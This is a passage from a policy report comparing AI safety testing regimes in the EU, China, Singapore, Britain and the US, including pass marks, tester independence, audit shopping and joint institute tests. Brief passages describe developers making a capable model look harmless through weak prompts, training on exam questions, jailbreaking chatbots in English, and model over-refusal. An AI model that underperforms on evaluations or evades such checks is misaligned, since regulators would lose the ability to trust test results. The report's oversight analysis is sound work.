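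Before going ahead, the office consults the AI Board. The panel's secretariat names three members to advise on the case. The office can also question the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before demanding more. If the answers aren't enough, the Commission adopts a decision that sets out what access it wants, on what conditions and by when. Only someone who has run such tests will know what to ask for. If the decision omits a version with the safeguards off, the testers may lose their first week because the model refuses their requests.

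Next, the Commission chooses the testers. It can use its own staff, appoint panel members directly, choose experts from a list it has already drawn up, or procure the work. FAR.AI's group would be an obvious choice, since it is building the tests. But the Commission has to check each expert's independence, and it must consider any contracts the expert has had with this or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. The Code of Practice encourages developers to hire outside evaluators from the same small pool of specialists, and the more they do so, the harder it will be to find an expert with no recent ties to the industry.

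The Commission must also consider whether an expert has evaluated models for it before. This is a reasonable safeguard against evaluators who depend on the Commission for work, but it is inconvenient for a routine service because experience with the procedure could count against an expert.

The test also has to run somewhere secure. If the developer hands over its weights, the Commission has to protect one of the most valuable files in the industry. Testers who work on the developer's computers instead have to trust that the developer has switched off its logs.

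If the model does give dangerous help, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or restrict the model. Before imposing a fine, it sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. Lawyers do most of the work at this stage, but they need the testers' help again to answer the developer's technical objections, and a contractor whose project has ended may not be available.

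The law sets no deadline for testing. The alert can take two weeks and the reply at least three. At the pace Google DeepMind reached in autumn 2026, a developer would release about three more models in those five weeks alone. A fine could still deter later offences, but to protect the public from the model in question, the Commission would need to use its urgent powers early, when its evidence is weakest.

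### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. The requests went to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and covered safety and copyright separately, according to the trade publication Forkast. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative until then and thinks it now expects companies to be prepared.

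By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The questions, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), show that the Commission still depends on the companies it supervises, even for a count of their incidents.

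By early December, the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92 or published any test results. It may have started an evaluation privately, but its other work suggests that it is still working out its method. In July, it and experts from 19 organisations discussed a system for scoring outside evaluators' skills and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes the views in the resulting report as open to change.

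On 27 November the office invited proposals for a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outside testers have employee-like access to a company's models, systems and staff over an extended period. This resembles Burnham's idea of placing independent experts inside AI companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks how long the testers should stay, what they should see, what they may publish, and on what grounds a company could redact their findings. The Commission's regulation has allowed it to demand employee-level access since August, before there was an agreed way to use that power.

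### Does the office have enough testers?

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024, before the powers began, that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people. The two units will have about 111 if all 40 planned recruits arrive and nobody leaves.

In November 2026 three nonprofits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made a related complaint in an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell also signed it. Uuk reports that the nonprofits want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about things like computing use and test results.

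The Commission has responded partly by citing the 40 safety staff, the planned recruits, the 60 experts and the new scientific adviser. It also defends a gradual approach, describing the "technical compliance dialogues" it has held with developers since 2025 as its first tool of choice. It says it has built the structures and skills it needs to use its formal powers if the dialogues fall short.

Starting with a conversation is reasonable, because a developer that fixes a weakness after a meeting reduces the risk sooner than one that contests a fine for a year. A small office can also read documents from 30 companies more easily than it can test 30 models. But a conversation can't show whether a developer's account is complete. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own testers have missed safeguard weaknesses that UK AISI later found, so even an honest account may be wrong.

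The target of 200 staff also doesn't distinguish lawyers from testers, which makes it less useful as a measure of testing capacity. The Commission could check that capacity better by evaluating one major model without waiting for an alert or a crisis. It would learn whether its demand for access was specific enough, whether any qualified expert passed the independence check, and how many of its own people the work occupied. It has the legal authority to do this now, and the second ground in Article 92 seems broad enough to cover it. The 40 new posts won't exist before 2027, so existing staff, panel members and contractors would probably do the first evaluation.

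## China's compulsory safety test for public AI services

China already tests far more AI services before release than any Western government does. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators, had completed the compulsory filing that includes a safety assessment, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The agency added 133 of them in September and October. At that rate, it clears about as many services every two weeks as UK AISI tested in its first two years. But the Chinese test is much shallower and mostly checks whether a service produces content that the government prohibits.

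### Which services need approval

China's safety test comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven national authorities issued jointly. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not internal research and use, as *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Pi, Li and Singh (2026) found in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that in practice this includes all AI services open to the public, wherever the developer is based. Apple, for example, had completed a filing for its AI features on tablets and laptops by 9 November 2026, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案*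 (2026).

Apps that only call a model someone else has already filed go through a lighter procedure. Local offices register these apps and had registered 955 by the end of October. China also has an older register of algorithms, which is largely a formality and had 5,822 entries in November 2025.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the filing of AI models is a licence or just paperwork. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, used interviews with Chinese lawyers to show that regulators test the models themselves and can keep them offline. Pi and colleagues likewise call the system pre-market approval. A company that skips the filing may face a forced takedown, a fine or, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the people responsible. A bad result therefore has a definite consequence, unlike in Britain or at the US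 centre.

### The test in numbers

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a testing method in February 2024 as a technical document, TC260-003. A translation by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, shows that it already included a keyword library and banks of test questions. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but Pi and colleagues found that it serves as the benchmark for approval. Some of the companies that take the test helped draft the standard, including Baidu, DeepSeek and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei.

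*Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), an English translation of the standard, lists 31 risks. Eight concern prohibited content, including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

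Each company builds its own question banks, and the standard sets these minimum sizes and pass marks:

| Check | Question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks in both |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
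| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of each type of data | At least 98% acceptable |

The main bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks that involve prohibited content or discrimination, and 20 on each of the other 14. That makes 17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130 questions, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870. It has to update the banks every month. It also keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering, which it updates every week.

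Companies must also check training data at the source. Before collecting text from a website, for example, a company examines a random sample, and it may not use the site if more than 5 per cent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy".

The standard applies its 90 per cent pass mark, which seems low, to the model's direct output, before other software processes it. Filters can then stop some of the remaining bad answers from reaching users.

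### A pass and a fail

Suppose a company wants to launch a travel assistant. Its reviewers find 62 bad answers in 1,000, and its software finds 48 in another 1,000, so the assistant scores 93.8 and 95.2 per cent. The assistant refuses 289 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96.3 per cent) and 9 of the 300 it should answer (3 per cent). Reviewers object to 110 of 4,000 items in the training data, which leaves 97.3 per cent acceptable, and the software accepts 98.4 per cent. The assistant passes all the numerical checks, but the company must also show that it has, for example, licences for its training data and a way for users to complain.

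A second company has built a homework tutor that is more cautious than the travel assistant. It gives far fewer bad answers, only 12 in 1,000, and refuses 299 of the 300 forbidden questions. But it avoids almost anything about Chinese history, so it also refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer (8 per cent) and fails the test. After retraining the tutor to answer history questions, the company has to repeat the other tests, because the tutor may now also answer some of the forbidden questions.

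The must-answer questions are a sensible part of the test because they stop a company from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive. They cover subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups and history.

Luck affects the result less than in a cyber test with ten runs, but a model that would refuse 93 per cent of all forbidden questions still has about a one in ten chance of reaching 95 per cent on a random sample of 300. If the company drew seven fresh samples, it would have a roughly even chance of passing at least once. An official who saw only the final report could not tell how many samples the company had drawn.

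### Who does the work, and how long it takes

The company does most of the testing. It submits a self-assessment along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords, its rules for labelling data and its user agreement. It also creates test accounts so that the provincial cyberspace office can try the model before launch.

Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices then run their own tests or only forward the documents to the central agency in Beijing. Some lawyers said the agency had outsourced tests to third parties, but Bit Wise did not know which ones. If officials object to the model's answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes over several rounds. It is almost impossible to fail permanently, and the government publishes only the successes. The interviews date from spring 2024, and the lawyers said the procedure kept changing.

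Officials have also asked for more than the written minimum. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions, according to an extract in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. Some companies now pay agencies to prepare their chatbots for the test, according to TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises a later *Journal* report.

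Tech Jack Solutions estimates that a full filing takes three to six months. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the city's average to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Even two months is slow for the industry, since Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3 in about that time.

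The number of filed services rose from 302 at the end of 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*) to 748 a year later (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026), and then by about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. If each filing takes two months, officials have about 100 open at any time. About 30 of those would be in Beijing, which had 30 per cent of the country's filed models in January (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity*, 2026).

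### How the system copes with the volume

Fixed pass marks save a lot of time because officials don't have to decide how safe each model must be. The lighter procedure for apps also saves time, since one filed model can support many products.

The regulator saves the most staff time by making applicants do the checking. For a text-only service, people have to check at least 1,000 answers, 600 questions about refusal and 4,000 items of training data. At one minute each, that takes about 93 hours. Fifty services a month would need about 29 full-time staff, paid by the companies rather than the regulator.

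The regulator therefore depends heavily on evidence from companies that want to launch. Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify such detailed submissions. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky test questions to improve a model and then retesting it, but its instructions for building the exam banks don't tell companies to keep those questions out of the exam. A company could train its model on the same questions it is later scored on, which is the mistake the International Network warns testers about. The provincial offices' own tests are a partial safeguard if officials use questions the company hasn't seen.

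Each company writes its own questions, so scores from different companies aren't comparable, and the public doesn't see them. A school choosing between two filed chatbots learns only that both were approved, so the system gives assurance to the regulator but very little to anyone else.

Updates are another weak point. Companies must reassess a model internally after an important update and report changes to their filing within ten working days. Yet the Cyberspace Administration recorded only one changed filing in September and October 2026, among more than 1,100 services. Some companies may file new versions as new services, but many updates seem to go ahead with only the company's own assessment.

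Many products also never enter the system. By July 2026, the first phase of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is over six times the number of services and apps registered by October, so most of these products had probably never been through the test.

### What a list of questions leaves out

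The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to carry out a cyber attack, help make a biological weapon or escape human control. Some questions about weapons would fit under terrorism or national security, but they would test only whether the model gives a prohibited answer, not what it could do without its safeguards.

The pass mark also applies to the average score across all questions. If a bank of 2,000 questions has only 20 on one risk, a model could answer all 20 badly and lose just one percentage point. A regulator might accept that for breaches of business ethics, but not for instructions to make a nerve agent, where a single accurate answer could cause a disaster.

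The test may still reduce more ordinary harms. Woo (2025), in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, reports that researchers outside China found Chinese chatbots often safer by some measures. They produced less violence and pornography and were less likely to steer people towards self-harm. The same models censor answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre and human rights. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, told Woo that Chinese chatbots can be easier to jailbreak than American ones when the user writes in English. American researchers also found that much of the censorship disappeared when they ran the models on their own computers. A government copying the Chinese procedure could replace the political questions, but it would still need a different kind of test for dangerous skills.

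Another gap is that internal use is exempt, so a developer can use its strongest model privately for months without filing. A question-and-answer test is also poorly suited to agents, whose actions can do damage even if every reply is harmless. China's standards body is preparing a compulsory national standard for AI agents, according to *Boiling the Frog* (2026).

### Chinese tests for dangerous capabilities

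Chinese officials do recognise these risks. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, point to the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 and the national computer emergency team updated in September 2025. The framework covers biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons and adds preventing "loss of control" as a principle, but it isn't binding.

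The most detailed Chinese proposal came in July 2025 from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise. Their voluntary framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add safeguards and oversight, and crossing a red line can stop further development or release. One red line for biology is making harmful agents easier to acquire and spread, and the framework names two existing benchmarks for measuring this, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench.

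In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, reported on its own tests of 15 code-writing models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model. This question is much closer to what UK AISI measures than anything in the filing test.

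Seventeen Chinese developers signed commitments in December 2024 to assess models before release, and a revised version in July 2025 included stronger assessment of misuse in "frontier fields". But only three of the 13 developers surveyed by Concordia AI had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without releasing the findings.

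Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require evaluations for catastrophic risks and to make leading developers commit in advance to specific safeguards at each level of capability. The filing system would be a useful basis for this, because the regulator can already hold back a launch and would need the extra tests for only a small share of services. The regulator couldn't leave the testing to applicants as it does now, though. An official with a test account can catch a chatbot that gives forbidden answers, but a company can make a capable model look harmless by giving it a poor prompt or too few tokens. To detect this, the regulator would have to rerun the test with its own specialists and secure computers.

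## Private testers: Singapore's pilot and proposals to license auditors

China's regulator handles more than a thousand services by making companies test their own. Singapore has tried a more independent approach, in which the government writes guidance and a specialist firm tests another company's product. Similar proposals in Britain and the United States would let a small public body oversee far more tests than it could run itself. Private firms can supply the labour, but they can't demand access to a model, and the companies they test usually pay them.

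### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 testing firms. About half of these organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including the United States and Britain. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 12 of the applications were for staff and five for customers or the public.

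The pilot covered finished applications, not the models inside them, because an application can fail even when its model is good. For example, Changi General Hospital has a tool that summarises patients' medical reports and recommends follow-up checks. The testing firm Softserve first compared the tool's final output with answers from a medical expert. It then checked whether the tool had extracted the right facts from the reports, and ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to find the correct recommendation. If the facts are right but the tool's recommendation is wrong, the hospital knows to fix the recommendation step.

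Changi Airport had two firms test its public chatbot. Guardrails AI invented different kinds of traveller and generated large numbers of questions they might ask, while PRISM Eval made thousands of attempts to provoke harmful answers. One measure was how many of the chatbot's refusals were mistakes. The must-answer questions in China's test serve a similar purpose.

Many of these exercises took the two teams a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. Most governments could staff tests of this size widely. At 100 hours each, testing the roughly 170 AI uses that US agencies labelled in 2024 as affecting rights or safety would take 17,000 hours, or about ten people working full-time for a year. The real figure would be higher, because the pilot's tests were small and agencies would have to repeat them after major updates.

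### What the testers found hard

Deciding what to test took much of the time. Most applications produce free text, so people have to agree on what counts as a good answer before they can score one. Even standard measures can be ambiguous. "Faithfulness" can mean that the source document supports everything in an answer, or only that nothing in the document contradicts it. A chatbot that invents a detail the document doesn't mention fails under the first definition but passes under the second. Two competent firms could therefore give the same chatbot very different scores.

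Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble finding or generating realistic test data. Changi General Hospital had old patient records, but experts had to annotate them again before an automatic test could use them. Other testers invented their data. Most used only a few hundred cases, which is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If an application gets through 300 cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.

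A guest article by Guardrails AI in the same report gets this calculation wrong. It states that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a one-in-10,000 failure with 99.99 per cent confidence. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in 10,000 prompts is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. Reaching 99.99 per cent takes about 92,000 prompts. An agency that hires a testing firm still needs someone who can spot a mistake like this.

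Thirteen or fourteen of the exercises (the report gives both figures) used a language model to grade the answers. The foundation recommends checking the grader against human experts and continuing to monitor it, because it can start making mistakes without anyone noticing. Those experts were hard to get, and the foundation found that organisations underestimate how much expert time a test needs.

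Testers had trouble repeating their results in only three exercises, where the application answered the same question differently each time. The true number may be higher, since the short schedule left little time to run a test twice.

IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results, which probably made companies more willing to join. As a result, the pilot provides almost no evidence about how safe the applications were or whether testing improved them, though it is good evidence that private firms can test real applications quickly.

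### From pilot to accreditation

The participants wanted common standards so that two testers who examined the same system would reach the same result. A government needs this reproducibility before it can treat reports from different firms as interchangeable. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* records that the participants also wanted accreditation for testers.

The pilot continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened on 7 July 2025, according to the entry *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) in the OECD's database of AI policies. The AI Verify Foundation introduces companies to testers, who may charge for their work, and has been arranging for public money to cover part of the fees. The foundation's guide for participants, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, says results will stay between the company and its tester unless they agree to share them. Regulators may observe unless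 a participant objects.

By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total seems to include the pilot's 17, since the newest group contained 13. If so, the sandbox added only 13 applications in its first ten months. Companies can afford the hours of testing, but few have chosen to pay for an independent test that no one requires.

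IMDA has meanwhile turned the lessons into written guidance. Its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) appeared in January, after more than 60 companies had commented on a draft. The voluntary kit covers five risks: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to malicious prompts. A second kit, released in October, covers AI agents. Testers who follow it check whether an agent finished its task, which tools it used, what data it opened and whether it stayed within its permissions. Singapore has also proposed an international standard for benchmarking and for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A main aim is to make results reproducible and comparable, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

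On 14 October 2026 the foundation accredited its first five testing firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Each firm had to pass technical, operational and financial checks, Chee reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (2026). Accreditation lasts one year and covers particular kinds of test, not every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). All five had taken part in the 2025 pilot, so the foundation has not yet shown that it can judge a firm it didn't already know.

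The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, which describes the scheme before its launch, lists technical competence, track record, finances, capacity and business activity in Singapore among the criteria, but not independence from the client. The foundation charges firms nothing, which makes it easier for small ones to apply. It also warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that a test doesn't cover later changes to the system.

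An official can therefore learn from the scheme which firms are competent to run a given test. To find out how a particular product performed, the official would have to ask its supplier for the report or commission a new one.

### Why Britain began with people instead of firms

Britain's AI assurance market is larger than Singapore's pilot would suggest, but the government doesn't know how good it is. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published on 3 September 2025, counts more than 524 companies with about 12,500 workers, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The government thinks this contribution could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if it removes barriers to adopting AI. That is optimistic, since it would take growth of about 30 per cent a year for eleven years. Independent testers make up only a small part of the market, because the total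 also includes companies that check their own AI.

The roadmap describes three ways to improve quality: certifying individual professionals, certifying particular methods such as a bias audit, or accrediting whole firms. Britain chose to begin with professionals.

Its main argument against accrediting firms is that the market is young and the services vary too much for one set of requirements. UKAS, the national accreditation service, would also have few technical standards to judge firms against. Certifying a method could suggest that experts agree on it when they don't, and could discourage firms from updating it. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under an established scheme for security products, it took an average of six months to a year, and many firms decided it cost too much.

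These are good reasons not to write one broad standard for every firm. They are weaker objections to Singapore's version, which recognises a firm for specific tests, using government guidance as the standard, and makes that recognition expire after a year. Britain could do the same for the few tests that already have a settled method. Certifying people also leaves a gap, because a well-trained auditor can still work for a firm that depends on one client or gives her three days for a job that needs three weeks.

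The plan has moved slowly. A consortium to develop the profession, chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a statement by the technology trade association techUK, lists three tasks for the consortium's first year: writing a voluntary code of ethics, defining the skills that different jobs need, and mapping the information that testers need from clients. Certification would come later, probably starting with auditors, so it is unlikely before mid-2027. Singapore accredited its first firms five months after announcing its scheme.

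The roadmap also promised a fund for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026. The fund is worth £11 million, about two months of UK AISI's budget. In July, the OECD database's entry *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed the fund as active but named no winners. techUK's *One year on* reports that a new Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory, will deliver the fund's objectives.

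One part of British accreditation already exists. In November 2025, UKAS accredited BSI, the national standards body, to certify companies' AI management systems (BSI, 2025). A certificate shows that a company has an orderly way of managing AI, but not how often a chatbot gives the wrong answer.

### A method for examining the whole organisation

Singapore's pilot deliberately left out the way a company builds and manages its AI. The prototype by Kim and colleagues covers this as well as the results, and is designed for an outside professional to use. It has four parts:

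- a table showing who is responsible for each stage of the system's life, from deciding to build it to monitoring it in use;
- interview questions for each group involved, including managers, developers, users and the people the system affects;
- a rubric that rates the work at each stage, and its results, against good practice;
- a template for the final report, with recommendations for improvement.

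These parts can reveal faults that a technical test would miss. If a housing agency uses a model to help decide who gets assistance, a tester might find that the model's predictions are accurate. Interviews might then show that caseworkers don't understand the scores, or that nobody is responsible for correcting a mistake.

The researchers tried the method on two real systems: a tool that labels business documents at a large company and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They concluded that the method was usable and could find problems specific to each system, but that it needed more flexibility and that the timing of an assessment mattered.

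This trial was very small, and the people who designed the method also applied it. The experts could judge only whether it looked useful. A rubric that depends on interviews leaves a lot of room for judgement, so a better test would compare two outside teams' ratings of the same system. Until someone runs that test, a government could sensibly use the prototype as a checklist, but not yet as a standard for accrediting firms.

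### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

A company can have its chatbot tested by giving the tester an account. Auditing a frontier developer is harder because much of the evidence is secret. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that show how much an auditor could check and how much they took on trust.

At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly reaches conclusions about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier AI and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

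AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. An auditor at these levels would accept still fewer of the company's assumptions and would examine all its relevant systems and procedures. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

A developer might say, for example, that a filter stops its model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. An AAL-1 auditor might attack the filter on a copy the company provides, and accept its word that customers get the same version. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read internal test results, interview the engineers and ask whether staff use the model without the filter. An AAL-3 auditor would want to confirm more of those answers directly, perhaps by examining the company's computer records. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that the company hadn't altered the records or prepared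 a special copy for the audit.

Auditors need more access at each successive level. Depending on the purpose, they may need the model's internal workings, details of its training, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. A company could protect the most sensitive material by letting only a few auditors see it, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Software could also summarise files that outsiders may not read, although the auditor then has to trust the summary. The British roadmap mentions a pilot of secure enclaves by UK AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. These are protected computing environments in which outsiders can evaluate a model without exposing its secrets.

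The levels would help officials compare reports. Without them, a two-week test of one model and a six-month investigation of a company may both be called an "audit". But a private auditor at any level gets only the access the developer agrees to give, unless a law or a customer demands more. The EU can already require a developer to give as much access as its own employees have, so the Commission could appoint private experts to do something close to an AAL-2 audit even if the company doesn't volunteer.

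Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, that would probably get more work if frontier audits became normal. Their judgement that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are out of reach is more credible because it limits what those organisations can sell.

### Who pays the auditor

In most of these schemes, the company being tested chooses and pays the tester. The tester may hope to be hired again, and the company may prefer a firm known for lenient reports. Singapore's confidentiality rule makes this harder to detect, because outsiders can't see whether a company has replaced a strict tester.

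Shopping around for testers can produce a misleading result even if every tester is honest. If a careful test has a 20 per cent chance of missing a serious fault, and a company hires three firms that make independent mistakes, the chance that at least one misses the fault is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. By publishing only the best report, the company more than doubles its chance of looking safe despite the fault.

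Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. A public register of audits would make those terms easier to enforce. If companies had to record every audit before it began, someone reading one audit report would know about any others and could ask to see them.

They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Developers could pay into a common fund, which a public body would use to hire and assign auditors. The body would have to know which audit firms are good, and a developer might be less open with an auditor it hadn't chosen. I think these drawbacks are worth accepting for the few most powerful models, where a lenient report could do the most harm.

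For ordinary government purchases, a simpler remedy is for the agency to hire the tester itself. GSA's contract clause already allows the government to test the language models it buys. An agency that hires a private firm for 100 hours to test a benefits assistant gets the report directly, and the firm's best way to win more work is to find faults before the agency's staff do. The tester must still have no business with the supplier and, unlike Scale AI at the Defense Department, no AI products of its own to sell.

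### Licensing auditors in the United States

Auditors also need oversight, and Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They think such a body could change its rules as quickly as the industry changes, while keeping the authority of the state.

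The draft Great American AI Act would instead have the US centre license the auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations. A licence is stronger than Singapore's voluntary accreditation if the law reserves certain audits for licensed firms, because a firm that lost its licence could no longer sell those audits. Licensing doesn't create demand by itself, so Congress would also have to require developers to be audited or give them a good reason to want it. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of government contracts, and requiring frontier developers that sell to the government to carry insurance for AI risks.

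Licensing could greatly reduce the centre's testing. At their autumn 2026 pace, three leading developers would release about 89 models in a year. If private bodies audited all of them and the centre repeated one audit in ten, the centre would run about nine tests a year, fewer than UK AISI ran in its first two years. The private bodies would still have to recruit from the few hundred people who already do this work, so in the short run the centre's supply of reports would grow faster than the number of evaluators worldwide.

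Random checks on this scale would also miss most bad audits. If a licensed firm does 20 audits in a year and wrongly passes two models, repeating two of the 20 at random has only a 19 per cent chance of catching at least one mistake. Repeating ten raises the chance to 76 per cent, but the centre would then be redoing half the firm's work. The centre would do better to choose which audits to repeat, starting with those of the most capable models, models that only narrowly passed, and models from developers that have recently changed auditors. It would need its own experienced testers and the same access to the models that the private auditors had.

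## Joint tests between national institutes

A test result is easier to trust if a second team can repeat the test and get the same result. National institutes have been running joint tests to try this since November 2024. In the first, three institutes tested one model on the same school arithmetic problems and got scores more than five percentage points apart.

### The network

The three belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which launched in San Francisco that month as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The launch also brought more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, as Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI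 Safety*.

The members dropped "safety" from the network's name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and made Britain the coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) cites a draft document describing a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. The British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, also mentions the pace of AI development. The new name suits the joint tests, which were studies of method from the start and were never meant to determine whether a model was safe to release.

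| Published | Institutes | Models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Arithmetic, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and UK in the lead, with most other members | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Unsafe requests in ten languages; hacking tasks for Mistral Large |
| July 2025 | All members except the US | Unnamed models A, B, E and F, with C and D as graders | Fraud and data leaks by agents in nine languages; hacking puzzles |

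### How an arithmetic score rose from 89.9 to 96.2

The arithmetic problems came from GSM8K, a public set that the best models could already solve almost completely. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. But the model scored 96.4 per cent in the US test, 94.8 in the UK's and 89.9 in Singapore's, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

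The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how the software picked the answer out of each reply and to the limit on the reply's length. For example, if the right answer is 42 but the limit cuts the model off halfway through its working, software that takes the last number in the reply might find a 14 and mark the problem wrong. Software that accepts only a bare number might reject "42 apples".

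Correcting these settings raised Singapore's score to 96.2, which is about 83 more right answers on GSM8K's standard test set of 1,319 problems. Singapore had originally marked about 133 answers wrong, so the settings accounted for over 60 per cent of the model's apparent mistakes. A written method that specified GSM8K, eight examples and step-by-step reasoning would have looked complete but allowed both scores.

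The remaining gap of 1.6 points between the US and the UK is about twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. The UK team seems to have used different worked examples, which could explain the gap.

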